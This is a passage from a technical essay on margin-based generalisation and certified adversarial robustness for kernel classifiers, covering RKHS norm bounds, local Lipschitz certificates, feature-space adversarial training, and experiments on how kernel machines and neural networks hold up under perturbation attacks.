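In these papers, a bound is "tight" if some distribution attains it, but other distributions can be much easier. For instance, if all the feature vectors lie in a plane, the classifiers have VC dimension 2 and generalise well even with tiny margins. *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (Sabato, Srebro and Tishby, 2013) characterises the number of examples needed for a given distribution by its margin-adapted dimension.

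### Adding the adversary to the tight bound

Theorem 2 concerns unperturbed inputs with finitely many coordinates. The extension to adversarial error below is not in the paper, but it follows from the theorem by an elementary argument.

First, the number of coordinates. Grønlund and colleagues remark that their own upper bound carries over to Hilbert spaces in general. For the 2025 theorem, note that c does not depend on the dimension, and apply the theorem in a growing sequence of finite-dimensional subspaces of the feature space. The event that it holds for every classifier in a subspace can only shrink as the subspace grows, but its probability never drops below 1 − η. With at least that probability, the bound therefore holds in all the subspaces at once. Every other classifier in the RKHS is a limit of classifiers in these subspaces, and its scores are the limits of theirs, so the bound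 covers it too. (In the limit, it applies to margins strictly below 0, as in the definition of adversarial error.)

Next, the adversary. As before, an adversarial mistake requires y g(x) < ω, where g = f/‖f‖ and ω is the greatest feature displacement within the budget. It is therefore enough to bound the probability of y g(x) − ω < 0. This difference is itself an inner product in a space with one more coordinate. Append −ω to the vector yΦ(x) and 1 to g. If K(x, x) ≤ 1, the first vector has length at most √(1 + ω²) and the second has length √2. Divide each by that number and give every example the label +1. The new margin is

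(y g(x) − ω)/√s, with s = 2(1 + ω²).

It is negative exactly when the normalised margin is below ω. Moving the label into the vector makes the constant lower the margins of both classes. If we kept the original labels and appended the constant to Φ(x), it would act as a bias, raising the margins of one class and lowering those of the other.

Theorem 2 with slack γ̄/√s now gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

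err(f, ε) ≤ M + c·[ √( M·( s·ln(e/M)/(γ̄²n) + ln(e/η)/n ) ) + s·ln(eγ̄²n/s)/(γ̄²n) + ln(e/η)/n ],

where M is the fraction of training examples with a normalised margin of at most ω + γ̄. The bound holds for every nonzero f in the RKHS and every γ̄ from √(s/n) to √s.

In the worked example, s is 2.02. Appending −√ω to the data vector and √ω to g gives the same difference, but both vectors have length at most √(1 + ω), so s falls to (1 + ω)², or 1.21. This version reduces to the ordinary bound when ε = 0. Appending −1 to the data vector and ω to g instead leaves s at 2(1 + ω²), but the data vectors then no longer depend on the budget, so the bound holds for all budgets at once.

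If every training example has a normalised margin above ω + γ̄, M is 0 and the excess falls like 1/(γ̄²n), up to a logarithm, instead of 1/(γ̄√n). With γ̄ = 0.2 and s = 1.21, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples shrinks the main remaining term about 60-fold, compared with 10-fold for the older complexity term.

### What the faster rate is worth

Since the paper does not give a value for c, its theorem provides no numbers. A PAC-Bayesian argument does, at the price of a slightly worse rate. Lecture notes from the University of Washington state the underlying result with explicit constants. Let Q be a distribution over classifiers that may depend on the data, and P one fixed beforehand. If q is the average error of Q on the training set, then with probability at least 1 − η its true average error is at most

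q + 2a + √(2qa), with a = (KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/η))/n.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. When q = 0, the term √(2qa) is zero, so only terms of order 1/n remain.

To use this for a kernel with K(x, x) = 1, let P be the distribution of a random function G drawn from the Gaussian process with covariance K, so G(x) is standard normal for every input x. Let Q be the distribution of μg + G, with μ fixed in advance. Then KL(Q‖P) = μ²/2. We count a mistake on an example when the random classifier's margin is below μ(ω + γ̄/2).

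Let q now be the probability that a standard normal number exceeds μγ̄/2. A training example with a normalised margin of at least ω + γ̄ produces a mistake with probability at most q. A fresh example with a normalised margin below ω produces one with probability at least 1 − q. If every training margin is at least ω + γ̄, it follows that

err(f, ε) ≤ (q + 2a + √(2qa))/(1 − q).

Increasing μ reduces q but increases a. For 10,000 examples, γ̄ = 0.2 and η = 0.05, a good choice is μ = 24, which gives q = 0.008, a = 0.030 and a bound of 0.091. The table compares this method, with a suitable μ for each n, to the Rademacher bound with its smaller last term. Both columns are for training sets in which no example has a normalised margin below 0.3.

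| Training examples | Rademacher bound | PAC-Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

The faster rate thus starts to improve the bound at around 10,000 examples, and at a million it makes the bound six times smaller. This improvement also depends on having very few small margins. If 5% of the 10,000 examples have margins below the threshold, as in the original example, the PAC-Bayesian bound is 0.17 and the Rademacher bound is 0.16.

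### Testing on fresh examples

Setting aside some data gives a simpler way to certify robustness. After training, one computes the classifier's normalised margins on examples not used in training or tuning. The share of these margins below ω estimates an upper bound on the adversarial error. This estimate needs neither the slack nor the complexity term, because the classifier is fixed before the test.

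With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality limits the estimation error to 0.012. If the test margins followed the curve of the worked example, 50 of them would fall below 0.1 and the adversarial error would be at most 0.5% + 1.2% = 1.7%. An exact binomial calculation reduces this to about 0.6%. The best training-set bound for the same curve was 13%. (Real test margins tend to be somewhat smaller than training margins, since training did not fit them.)

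A single test set is also enough for every budget. By the sharp form of the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, the true curve is at most 0.012 above the test curve at all thresholds simultaneously, with the same 95% confidence.

Even when data are scarce, testing on held-out examples gives a tighter bound than the training-set bound. With 1,000 examples, setting aside 200 for testing limits the estimation error to 0.087, whereas the complexity term for all 1,000 examples is 0.32 at γ̄ = 0.2. The classifier then has a fifth less training data, but its accuracy would have to fall a great deal before the training-set bound was tighter.

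The training-set bound still has the formal advantage that it stays valid however much someone tunes the classifier against the training set, provided that the kernel and the candidate slacks stay fixed. A test set can check many classifiers if they are listed in advance, and the estimation error rises only from 0.012 for one classifier to 0.022 for 1,000. But if someone adjusts the classifier after seeing the test results and tests again, the list is no longer fixed and this calculation fails.

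A test result also doesn't explain the robustness it measures, whereas the bound relates robustness to two quantities that training can control, the norm ‖f‖ and the margins. The soft-margin support vector machine minimises ‖f‖² + λΣξᵢ, where ξᵢ is the amount by which the margin of example i falls short of 1, so λ sets the trade-off between a small norm and few small margins. Increasing the budget ε makes a small norm more important, because the adversary's share of the raw threshold is ω‖f‖.

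## Why the norm overstates the effect of a perturbation

The bound holds against an adversary who can move Φ(x) by ε in any direction in feature space, but a real adversary can reach only the feature vectors of nearby inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, the feature vectors of all possible inputs form a thin curved surface in an infinite-dimensional space, and the most harmful direction, directly opposite f, usually points off that surface.

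The norm ‖f‖ is the largest value of ⟨f, u⟩ over all vectors u of length at most 1. If the feature map is non-expansive, every difference Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x) with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 is such a vector, but most such vectors are not differences of this kind. Bietti and colleagues use this fact to obtain lower bounds on the norm. Restricting u to differences between feature vectors, each divided by the distance between the inputs, gives the Lipschitz constant of f, written Lip(f) here. For any input x and any perturbation of length at most ε, then,

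change in score at x ≤ Lip(f)·ε ≤ ‖f‖·ε.

The first inequality is looser when f is steep in some places but not near x. The second is loose because it also covers changes in feature space that a real adversary cannot make.

### A hundred clusters

Suppose the data form 100 tight clusters in a space with 100 coordinates, with the centre of cluster i at 4.24 on the i-th axis, so that any two centres are 6 apart. Half the clusters have the label +1 and half −1. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the kernel value for two different centres is exp(−18), or about 0.000000015, so their feature vectors are practically at right angles. The classifier

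f(x) = y₁K(c₁, x) + … + y₁₀₀K(c₁₀₀, x)

therefore has height 1 or −1 at each centre. Its squared norm is 100 and its norm is 10. The normalised margin at every centre is 0.1, and so is the radius that the norm certifies.

Close to a centre, f is a single bump whose height at distance r is exp(−r²/2). A perturbation of length 0.1 from the centre lowers the score from 1 to 0.995. The bound from the norm is a drop of 1, which is 200 times the actual drop. The bump is steepest at r = 1, where its slope is 0.61, and the other bumps are too far away to change this noticeably, so Lip(f) is about 0.61. This certifies a radius of 1.65 around the centre. The decision boundary is about 3 from the centre, halfway to the nearest centre of the opposite class.

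It is easy to work out what the feature-space adversary does here. Starting from a positive centre c₁, the cheapest way to bring the score to 0 is to subtract 0.01·f from Φ(c₁), a move of length 0.1. An input with the resulting feature vector would have to satisfy three conditions:

- Its similarity to c₁ is 0.99, so it lies 0.14 from c₁.
- Its similarity to each of the 50 negative centres is 0.01, so it lies 3.03 from every one of them.
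- Its similarity to each of the other 49 positive centres is −0.01.

The first two conditions contradict each other, because the negative centres are 6 away from c₁. The third is impossible on its own, since a Gaussian kernel is never negative.

Each cluster adds 1 to the squared norm, regardless of its location. With 400 clusters instead of 100, the norm would be 20 and the certified radius 0.05, even though the original bumps would be unchanged. The norm adds up the variation of f over the whole input space, but an adversary can exploit only the variation within reach of one input.

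The error bound is loose because it also relies on the norm. Every normalised margin is 0.1, so the bound is vacuous for any budget above about 0.1, however many training examples there are, although the true adversarial error is zero for budgets up to nearly 3. The bound improves if we take the version that holds at every threshold and use the Lipschitz constant instead of the norm to set the threshold. After normalising, the Lipschitz constant is 0.061, so a budget of 0.5 requires a threshold of 0.03 and allows a slack of 0.069. At 95% confidence, the bound is then 0.045 with a million examples but 0.45 with 10,000, because the complexity term still depends on the norm.

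### A wider kernel

The feature displacement is roughly ε/σ, so a wider kernel reduces it, but this doesn't necessarily make the classifier more robust. The table shows the results of fitting the same 100 centres exactly with other widths and with the linear kernel.

| Kernel | Norm | Radius certified by the norm | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
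| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 10.1 | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| Gaussian, σ = 5 | 14.0 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Linear | 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

As the kernel widens, the certified radius grows but the true distance to the boundary shrinks. When the kernel is narrow, the score near a centre depends only on that centre, so an adversary has to move the input most of the way to another cluster. Every centre influences the score everywhere when the kernel is wide, so an adversary can combine many small effects. At σ = 5, the nearest point on the boundary differs from the centre by 0.12 in one coordinate and 0.06 in each of the other 99.

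The norm bound is most accurate for the least robust classifier. Choosing the kernel width to maximise the certified radius would select the linear kernel, even though its boundary is seven times closer to the data than that of the narrowest Gaussian. That choice would still make sense for someone who needs a proof and has no better one than the norm bound.

### Training against the feature-space adversary

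The soft-margin support vector machine balances a small norm against a small total hinge loss. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2009) connected this trade-off to robustness. As Bietti and colleagues summarise it, when the data are not separable, penalising the norm is equivalent to minimising the worst-case hinge loss. For kernel methods, the equivalence holds only if the adversary can move the feature vectors in any direction.

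An adversary with a total movement c to divide among the training examples can raise the total hinge loss by at most c‖f‖, because moving one feature vector by a distance a lowers its margin, and so raises its loss, by at most a‖f‖. If some example has a margin of 1 or less, its loss rises by exactly as much as its margin falls, so moving that example alone by c can raise the total loss by the full c‖f‖. When no classifier separates the data, every classifier has such an example, and the worst-case total loss is the total loss on the unperturbed data plus c‖f‖.

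If each example instead has its own budget ε, its worst-case loss is max(0, 1 − y f(x) + ε‖f‖), which is zero when the margin y f(x) is at least 1 + ε‖f‖. Bietti and colleagues note that regularisation may then weaken automatically when the data are easy to separate. They also warn that training against input perturbations may favour stability near the training examples while the norm becomes large. A classifier with a large norm can therefore be robust near the data, as in the cluster example.

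Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, train regression models directly against the feature-space adversary. They minimise the average over the training set of

max over ‖d‖ ≤ δ of (y − ⟨f, Φ(x) + d⟩)²,

where d is now a movement in the feature space and δ its greatest length. The adversary can change the prediction by at most δ‖f‖ and will do so in whichever direction increases the error, so the maximum equals

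(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a term δ²‖f‖² as in ridge regression, and a cross term 2δ‖f‖·|y − f(x)|. Ribeiro and colleagues minimise this loss by solving a sequence of weighted ridge regressions, which usually converges within a few steps. Training against input perturbations is much harder, because finding the worst perturbation of even one input is generally intractable.

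If no permitted input perturbation moves the feature vector by more than δ, the feature-space loss is at least as large as the loss under input perturbations, for every f. The paper lists input radii meant to meet this condition for particular kernels, but several are wrong. The derivation for the Gaussian kernel treats 2 − 2K(x, x′) as the displacement, but it is the squared displacement. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the listed radius is 0.32 and the correct one is 0.10. For the polynomial kernel, the proof shows that a small displacement implies a small perturbation, which is the converse of the required statement. These mistakes do not affect the general condition.

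Their generalisation bound concerns a different kind of error from the one studied here. Suppose yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + τwᵢ, where f* has norm R, the noise values wᵢ have mean square 1, and τ is the noise level. Let G be the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ g(xᵢ) over functions g of norm at most 1. The mean squared difference between the fitted function and f* at the training inputs is then at most

4(2τR/δ + R²)(δ + G)².

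For Gaussian noise and a kernel with K(x, x) = 1, G is typically about 1/√n, by the same calculation that gave the Rademacher complexity of an RKHS ball. Choosing δ = 1/√n makes the bound about 32τR/√n + 16R²/n. This choice does not require knowing the noise level, whereas ridge regression needs a penalty proportional to τ/R to get the same rate. But the bound applies to the error on unperturbed training inputs, and δ shrinks as n grows. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a fixed δ when the aim is robustness.

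The trained models were tested by attacking their inputs. The table shows results for predicting the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight measurements. The score is R², the share of the variance in age that the model explains. It is negative when the model does worse than always predicting the average age.

| Training method | No attack | l2 attack, ε = 0.1 | Attack changing each coordinate by up to 0.1 |
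|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Against l2 input perturbations | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Against the feature-space adversary, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Against the feature-space adversary, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A small δ made the classifier considerably more robust with almost no loss in clean score. The larger δ reduced the clean score by a third and did worse than the smaller one under the l2 attack. On wine-quality data, raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the clean score from 0.40 to 0.16. One would expect such losses from defending against an adversary far stronger than any real one.

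Training against input perturbations barely improved on ridge regression, even under attacks of the same kind. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. The input-space training may have found poor solutions, so the comparison does not show that the feature-space adversary is better to train against.

### Bounding the score near one input

The norm gives the same bound at every x, whereas a local bound uses the distance from x to each training input. For a Gaussian classifier, the local bound requires only elementary calculations. Each term αᵢK(xᵢ, x) of the score is a bump centred on xᵢ. At distance r from its centre, it has slope |αᵢ|(r/σ²)exp(−r²/2σ²), which is greatest at r = σ, where it equals 0.61|αᵢ|/σ. Adding these greatest slopes over all bumps gives an upper bound on Lip(f). In the cluster example this upper bound is 61, six times the bound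 from the norm, because it allows for a point at distance 1 from all 100 centres, when no such point exists.

A local Lipschitz constant ℓ bounds the slope of f only at inputs within a distance R of x. If x is at distance rᵢ from xᵢ, these inputs are between rᵢ − R and rᵢ + R from xᵢ. Adding up the greatest slope of each bump over that range gives ℓ. The prediction at x cannot change within a distance of R or |f(x)|/ℓ, whichever is smaller. At a cluster centre, R = 1.58 gives ℓ = 0.63 and a certified radius of 1.58, almost as large as the radius of 1.65 from the exact global constant. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, which certified Gaussian classifiers on MNIST, bases its lower bounds on local Lipschitz constants in this way.

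Bounding the score itself does better still. Suppose f(x) is positive. A perturbation of length ε cannot reduce a bump with a positive coefficient below its height at distance rᵢ + ε, and cannot raise a bump with a negative coefficient above its height at distance rᵢ − ε (or at 0, if that is negative). If the positive bumps still outweigh the negative ones after these changes, the prediction is safe. At a positive cluster centre the condition is approximately

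exp(−ε²/2) > 50·exp(−(6 − ε)²/2),

which holds up to ε = 2.35. This is 78% of the true distance to the boundary and more than 23 times the radius that the norm certifies.

The rest of the gap comes from treating each bump separately, as if one perturbation could move straight towards all 50 negative centres at once. For a classifier with thousands of bumps and large coefficients that partly cancel, this method can give a weaker certificate than the norm, which accounts for the cancellation. Both certificates are valid, so one can compute both at each input and keep the larger.

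Local certificates computed on fresh examples also give a bound on the adversarial error. The share of examples that are misclassified or lack a certificate of radius ε estimates an upper bound on the error, as in the earlier test with normalised margins. If 10,000 fresh examples from the 100 clusters all have certificates of radius 2, the adversarial error at ε = 2 is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence. This method does not work on the training set, because we would need to bound the complexity of the local certificates, which depend on f in a complicated way.

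Training can target local slopes too. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* adds to the loss a penalty on the gradient of f at each training input, along with the usual penalty on the norm. The solution then includes derivatives of the kernel:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) + Σᵢ βᵢ·∇K(x, xᵢ),

where the gradient is with respect to xᵢ and each βᵢ is a vector with one entry per input coordinate. This f still belongs to the RKHS, and its norm has a closed formula with additional terms for the βᵢ, so the error bound applies. The method requires a twice-differentiable kernel, which excludes the Laplacian, and it controls the slope only at the training inputs themselves. It is also slow. Training a ten-class classifier took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression.

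### Attacks that limit the change to each pixel

Many experiments use an l∞ budget, commonly 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. For a 32 by 32 colour image, multiplying this budget by √d gives an l2 length of 1.74. A guarantee against all perturbations up to that length covers every perturbation within the l∞ budget. But it also covers a change of 1.74 to a single pixel, which is larger than the pixel's whole range when image values lie between 0 and 1.

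For a linear classifier, we can calculate how much the conversion overstates the effect of a perturbation. The l∞ adversary can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, while the bound from the converted budget is ε√d·‖w‖₂. These are equal only if all d weights have the same absolute value. If 100 of the 3,072 weights have the same nonzero absolute value and the rest are zero, ‖w‖₁ is 10‖w‖₂, so the conversion overstates the effect by a factor of about 5.5.

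A budget of 1.74 is large for a norm-based bound. In the earlier worked example with σ = 5 and 10,000 training examples, it raises the feature displacement from 0.10 to 0.34. With the slack still at 0.2, the bound rises from 0.19 to about 0.40. A Gaussian classifier's norm-certified radius cannot exceed 1.18σ, so when σ is below 1.48, the norm cannot certify any input at this budget.

### Kernel classifiers under attack

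If perturbations changed a classifier's output as much as the norm allows, attacks should defeat most kernel classifiers at quite small budgets. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* tests this on five image datasets: FashionMNIST (photographs of clothes), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), QMNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and a few pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. The classifiers include ridge regression, support vector machines and logistic regression, with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. The main attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the loss and returns it to the permitted region after each step.

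The table compares a Laplacian-kernel support vector machine with two convolutional networks, the small LeNet-5 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. All three were trained normally, without attacks. The figures are the percentages of test images each model classified correctly under an l∞ attack.

| l∞ budget | FashionMNIST: SVM | LeNet | WideResNet | KMNIST: SVM | LeNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
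| 0 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 93.6 | 90.5 | 95.5 | 98.6 |
| 4/255 | 82.2 | 55.7 | 13.5 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 97.6 |
| 8/255 | 69.1 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 95.0 |
| 20/255 | 34.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 30.7 |
| 32/255 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 |

On FashionMNIST, the kernel classifier was far more robust than either network. On KMNIST, both networks were more robust to attacks up to 8/255, and the kernel classifier was more robust only to larger ones. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, LeNet was about as robust as the kernel classifiers under l2 attacks and more robust under l∞ attacks. On Adult, a table of census data, a fully connected network was more robust than kernel ridge regression.

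Kernel logistic regression has the highest accuracy under attack at large budgets. On KMNIST at 40/255, the paper reports 73.4% for the Gaussian version and 28.0% for a LeNet trained on attacked images. For these 784-pixel images, that budget corresponds to an l2 length of 4.4. Even at the largest possible normalised margin, the norm could certify such a radius only if σ exceeded 3.7. This robustness came with lower clean accuracy, which on FashionMNIST was 87.0% for Gaussian logistic regression and 90.5% for LeNet.

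In the same experiments, one attack greatly overestimated robustness. The target was a random-feature classifier, which approximates a kernel classifier with a finite number of randomly chosen waves. With the Laplacian kernel on KMNIST, its accuracy at 8/255 was 84.6% under projected gradient descent but only 30.1% under a gradient-free attack of the kind Uesato and colleagues used. At 20/255, the figures were 81.1% and 8.6%. The paper attributes the failure of projected gradient descent to the very high frequencies among the waves, which make the exact gradient a poor guide to how the score will change.

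For the full kernel classifiers, the second attack was weaker, which is evidence against the same problem there. At 8/255 on FashionMNIST, it left the Laplacian support vector machine with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 69.1% under projected gradient descent. Still, another attack could be stronger than either, and their designers developed both mainly against neural networks. The detailed comparison of the two attacks for Gaussian logistic regression also omits KMNIST, where that classifier had a large advantage.

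### What changing the kernel did

The same experiments varied the smoothness of the kernel, its width and the ridge penalty. On a simple reading of the norm bound, a smoother kernel, a greater width and a stronger penalty should all help, because the first two reduce the feature displacement and the third reduces the norm. The results mostly did not follow this pattern:

- Matérn kernels with a higher smoothness ν were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST. There was no clear pattern on FashionMNIST.
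- For the Laplacian kernel, smaller widths generally gave higher accuracy under strong attacks, sometimes at the cost of clean accuracy. For the Gaussian kernel, the effect of width varied between datasets.
- Small and moderate ridge penalties made little difference. Strong ones improved robustness to large perturbations on three of four datasets, but not on SVHN, and reduced clean accuracy.

The cluster example may explain the last two results. A wider kernel lets an adversary combine small effects from many training points, which can bring the boundary closer even as the certified radius grows. When the feature vectors of the centres are nearly orthogonal, ridge regression with penalty λ divides every coefficient by about 1 + λ. The norm and all the margins shrink by the same factor, so the predictions and normalised margins do not change, and the smaller norm does not help.

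In this example, the norm also overstates the effect of a perturbation more for a less smooth kernel. With a Laplacian kernel and σ = 1, the certified radius at each centre is 0.005, a twentieth of the Gaussian figure, but the boundary is about 2.4 away, not much closer than the 3 for the Gaussian kernel. The Gaussian kernel is still more robust here, so the example does not explain why smoother kernels did worse on three real datasets.

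None of this contradicts the bound, which is an upper limit and may rank classifiers wrongly. The experiments do not show that it ranked these classifiers wrongly, because the paper reports neither norms nor normalised margins. The threshold's effect depends on the norm as well as the displacement, and the norm changes with the kernel. A rougher or narrower kernel could have given larger normalised margins on these datasets, as the Laplacian did for the two-point example with σ = 5. The comparisons of smoothness, width and penalty also rely on projected gradient descent alone, and a stronger attack might change the rankings.

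Learning the kernel from the data complicates both the norm comparison and the error bound. Recursive feature machines replace the distance ‖x − x′‖ with one that stretches the directions in which the current classifier changes most, and then retrain. On SVHN, with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.05, this raised clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5% but lowered accuracy at perturbation size 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%. Stretching a direction increases the Lipschitz constant of the feature map, so any comparison of the norms before and after must include that constant. The error bound also assumes that the kernel was fixed before the training set was seen. To use the bound with a learned kernel, one must learn the kernel on separate data or extend the union bound to cover every kernel the procedure might have produced.

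## Label noise, exact fitting and the growth of the norm

A tighter Lipschitz constant lowers the threshold in the error bound, but the complexity term still contains the RKHS norm. More training data reduce that term only if the norm grows more slowly than √n. For classifiers that fit every training label, the norm can grow faster than that, which makes the bound vacuous even without an adversary.

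### Points far apart

If n training points are so far apart that the Gaussian kernel between any two is practically zero, each point adds 1 to the squared norm of the classifier that fits the labels exactly, as each of the hundred cluster centres did in the previous section. The norm is therefore √n, and every normalised margin is 1/√n.

Even at ε = 0, no slack γ̄ gives a useful bound. If γ̄ is at most 1/√n, the complexity term 2/(γ̄√n) is at least 2. If γ̄ is larger, every training example falls below the threshold and the empirical margin error is 100%. For these larger slacks, the ramp average is 1 − 1/(γ̄√n), and adding the complexity term gives 1 + 1/(γ̄√n), which still exceeds 1 for every n.

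The bound cannot guarantee an error below 50% here, because the norm and the margins would be the same if the labels were coin flips, and no classifier can predict coin flips on fresh examples with better than 50% accuracy. With the hundred clusters, by contrast, new examples land in existing clusters, so the norm stays near 10 however large n becomes.

### Noisy labels raise the norm

Label noise means that the same input can come with either label, because of mistakes or real ambiguity. Even the best classifier then has some error p > 0 on fresh examples. A classifier that nevertheless fits every training label must have a large norm, and the margin bound itself proves this. Suppose K(x, x) = 1 and some f of norm at most λ has a margin of at least t on every training example. With λ and t fixed in advance, the bound at ε = 0 gives

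p ≤ 2λ/(t√n) + √(ln(1/η)/(2n)).

So with probability at least 1 − η, every f with such margins has a norm of at least about pt√n/2. For p = 10%, t = 1 and η = 5%, the lower bound is 4.4 with 10,000 examples and 49 with a million. The complexity term at slack t therefore never falls much below p, for any kernel.

This alone would not make the bound useless, since a value between 10% and 50% would still be informative. For very smooth kernels, however, Belkin and colleagues proved that the norm grows much faster. Their theorem assumes that

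- the n examples are independent draws from one distribution, with inputs in a bounded region of d-dimensional space,
- the label is not a deterministic function of the input on some set of positive probability,
- the kernel is Gaussian, and h has a margin above a fixed t > 0 on the training data.

Then, with high probability,

‖h‖ > A·exp(B·n^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants that depend on t. The margin condition rules out shrinking h to make its norm small. The paper's definition asks for this margin on only a fixed portion of the examples, but its proof needs it on all of them. Exact fitting to ±1 satisfies the stronger condition for any t below 1.

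The proof uses the hinge loss with margin t, max(0, t − y h(x)). This loss is zero on every training example, but its average on fresh examples is at least 2tp, because no score gives zero loss for both labels of an ambiguous input. The gap between the sample and population losses therefore does not shrink as n grows.

The fat-shattering dimension limits how large this gap can be. Roughly, it is the largest number of points at which the class can realise every pattern of high and low scores separated by a fixed amount. A gap that stays constant requires this dimension to grow at least in proportion to n. But because Gaussian-kernel functions are so smooth, the dimension of an RKHS ball of radius R grows only like (log R)^d. Hence (log R)^d must be at least of order n, so R must grow at least exponentially in n^(1/d).

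### Smooth and rough kernels on a line

A few points are enough to show the difference between kernels. The points are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 with alternating labels, and each classifier fits the labels exactly with σ = 1. The last column gives the smallest Lipschitz constant that a function fitting these labels can have.

| Points | Gaussian norm | Laplacian norm | Smallest Lipschitz constant |
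|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 3.03 | 4 |
| 4 | 92 | 4.38 | 6 |

With four points, the Gaussian norm is already 15 times the necessary Lipschitz constant. A Gaussian-kernel function can turn quickly only by combining large coefficients that almost cancel.

The theorem also covers other very smooth kernels, such as inverse multiquadrics, but not the Laplacian. For the Laplacian on this line, the squared norm is exactly 1 + (n − 1)(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the kernel value for neighbouring points. The norm therefore grows roughly in proportion to n and reaches 140 at 100 points. On an even grid in d dimensions, fitting arbitrary labels requires a Laplacian norm of order at most √n·n^(1/(2d)), which is close to √n for large d. The norm also grows only polynomially for Matérn kernels of fixed smoothness.

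The growth of the theorem's lower bound on the norm depends heavily on the dimension d. When n rises from a thousand to a million, n^(1/d) goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000 in one dimension, from 2 to 4 in ten dimensions, and from 1.009 to 1.018 in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. If A and B were both 1, the bound in ten dimensions would not pass √n until n reached about 10¹¹. The theorem doesn't give values for these constants, so for image data one has to measure the norm.

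### Good predictions from classifiers with large norms

Belkin and colleagues fitted Gaussian and Laplacian kernel classifiers exactly to six real datasets of images, speech and text. These classifiers predicted about as well as classifiers whose training was stopped early. For the Gaussian kernel, stopping at the best point lowered the test error by less than one percentage point on five datasets and by 2.6 points on the sixth, 20 Newsgroups.

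Good results on data with few wrong labels do not contradict margin theory, so the experiments also included data with added label noise. In one synthetic dataset, two classes lie far apart along one of 50 coordinates. Randomising 1% of the labels increased the Gaussian classifier's norm more than tenfold, but its test error stayed close to the best possible. In a second synthetic dataset, the classes overlap and even the best classifier has an error of 15.9%. Adding noise to this dataset changed the norm little, because fitting the original labels already required a large norm.

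The same contrast appeared in real data. Randomising 1% of the labels significantly increased the norm on MNIST, whereas randomising 10% had little effect on TIMIT, a speech dataset that is already noisy. The measured norms are probably too low, since solving for the coefficients is numerically unstable.

With 15,000 MNIST digits and 10% of the labels randomised, the test error was 12.2% for the Gaussian kernel and 11.4% for the Laplacian. One randomised label in ten is right by chance, so an error of at least 9% was unavoidable. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, had an error of 21.2%.

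The smooth Gaussian kernel had much more difficulty fitting noise than the Laplacian kernel. Gaussian classifiers needed 873 passes through the data to fit random MNIST labels and 20 to fit the real labels, while Laplacian classifiers needed 7 and 4. The two kernels had similar test errors, so the difficulty of fitting noise did not predict how well the classifiers generalised.

Belkin and colleagues concluded that kernel methods need a theory that does not rely on the norm. Any bound that explained their noisy experiments would also need tight constants, because it would have to lie between the noise level and the error of random guessing. Their experiments measured only ordinary error, so they do not show that a large norm is harmless under adversarial attack.

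### How much a worst case over the class can say

A bound could fail in these experiments because its proof uses loose inequalities, or because the worst classifier of a given norm is much worse than the trained one. Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, separated these explanations by calculating the worst case exactly. Uniform convergence means bounding the gap between sample and population over a whole class of functions, which is how the margin bound works.

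They studied regression with random features, a finite approximation to a kernel method. The target is a linear function plus Gaussian noise, and the sample size n and the number of features grow in proportion to the input dimension d. They compared the smallest-norm function that fits the data with the ball of functions whose squared norm is at most slightly larger, for example 1.5 times. The table gives the growth in terms of r = n/d, for an unlimited number of features.

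| Quantity | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the fitted function | constant | r |
| Worst gap over the ball | r^(−1/2) | r^(1/2) |
| Worst test error among exact fits in the ball | r^(−1) | constant |
| Actual test error | r^(−2) | r^(−1) |

In the last three rows, the noisy column excludes the noise variance, which no predictor can avoid. With noise, the actual error falls towards its minimum while the worst gap over the ball grows without limit. Restricting the class to functions that fit the data exactly, an idea Yang and colleagues credit to Zhou and others, stops the growth but still does not capture the improvement with more data. The exact formulas depend on unproved technical assumptions about random matrices, and the powers of r come from fitting lines to numerical values of the formulas.

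The divergence does not carry over directly to the margin bound. For squared error, the worst gap grows like ‖f‖²/√r, because a large score also makes the loss steeper. The margin bound uses a ramp loss, whose slope is limited, so its complexity term grows only like ‖f‖/√n. If the squared norm grows in proportion to n, as it does when the points are far apart, this term stays constant, and more data neither improve nor worsen the margin bound.

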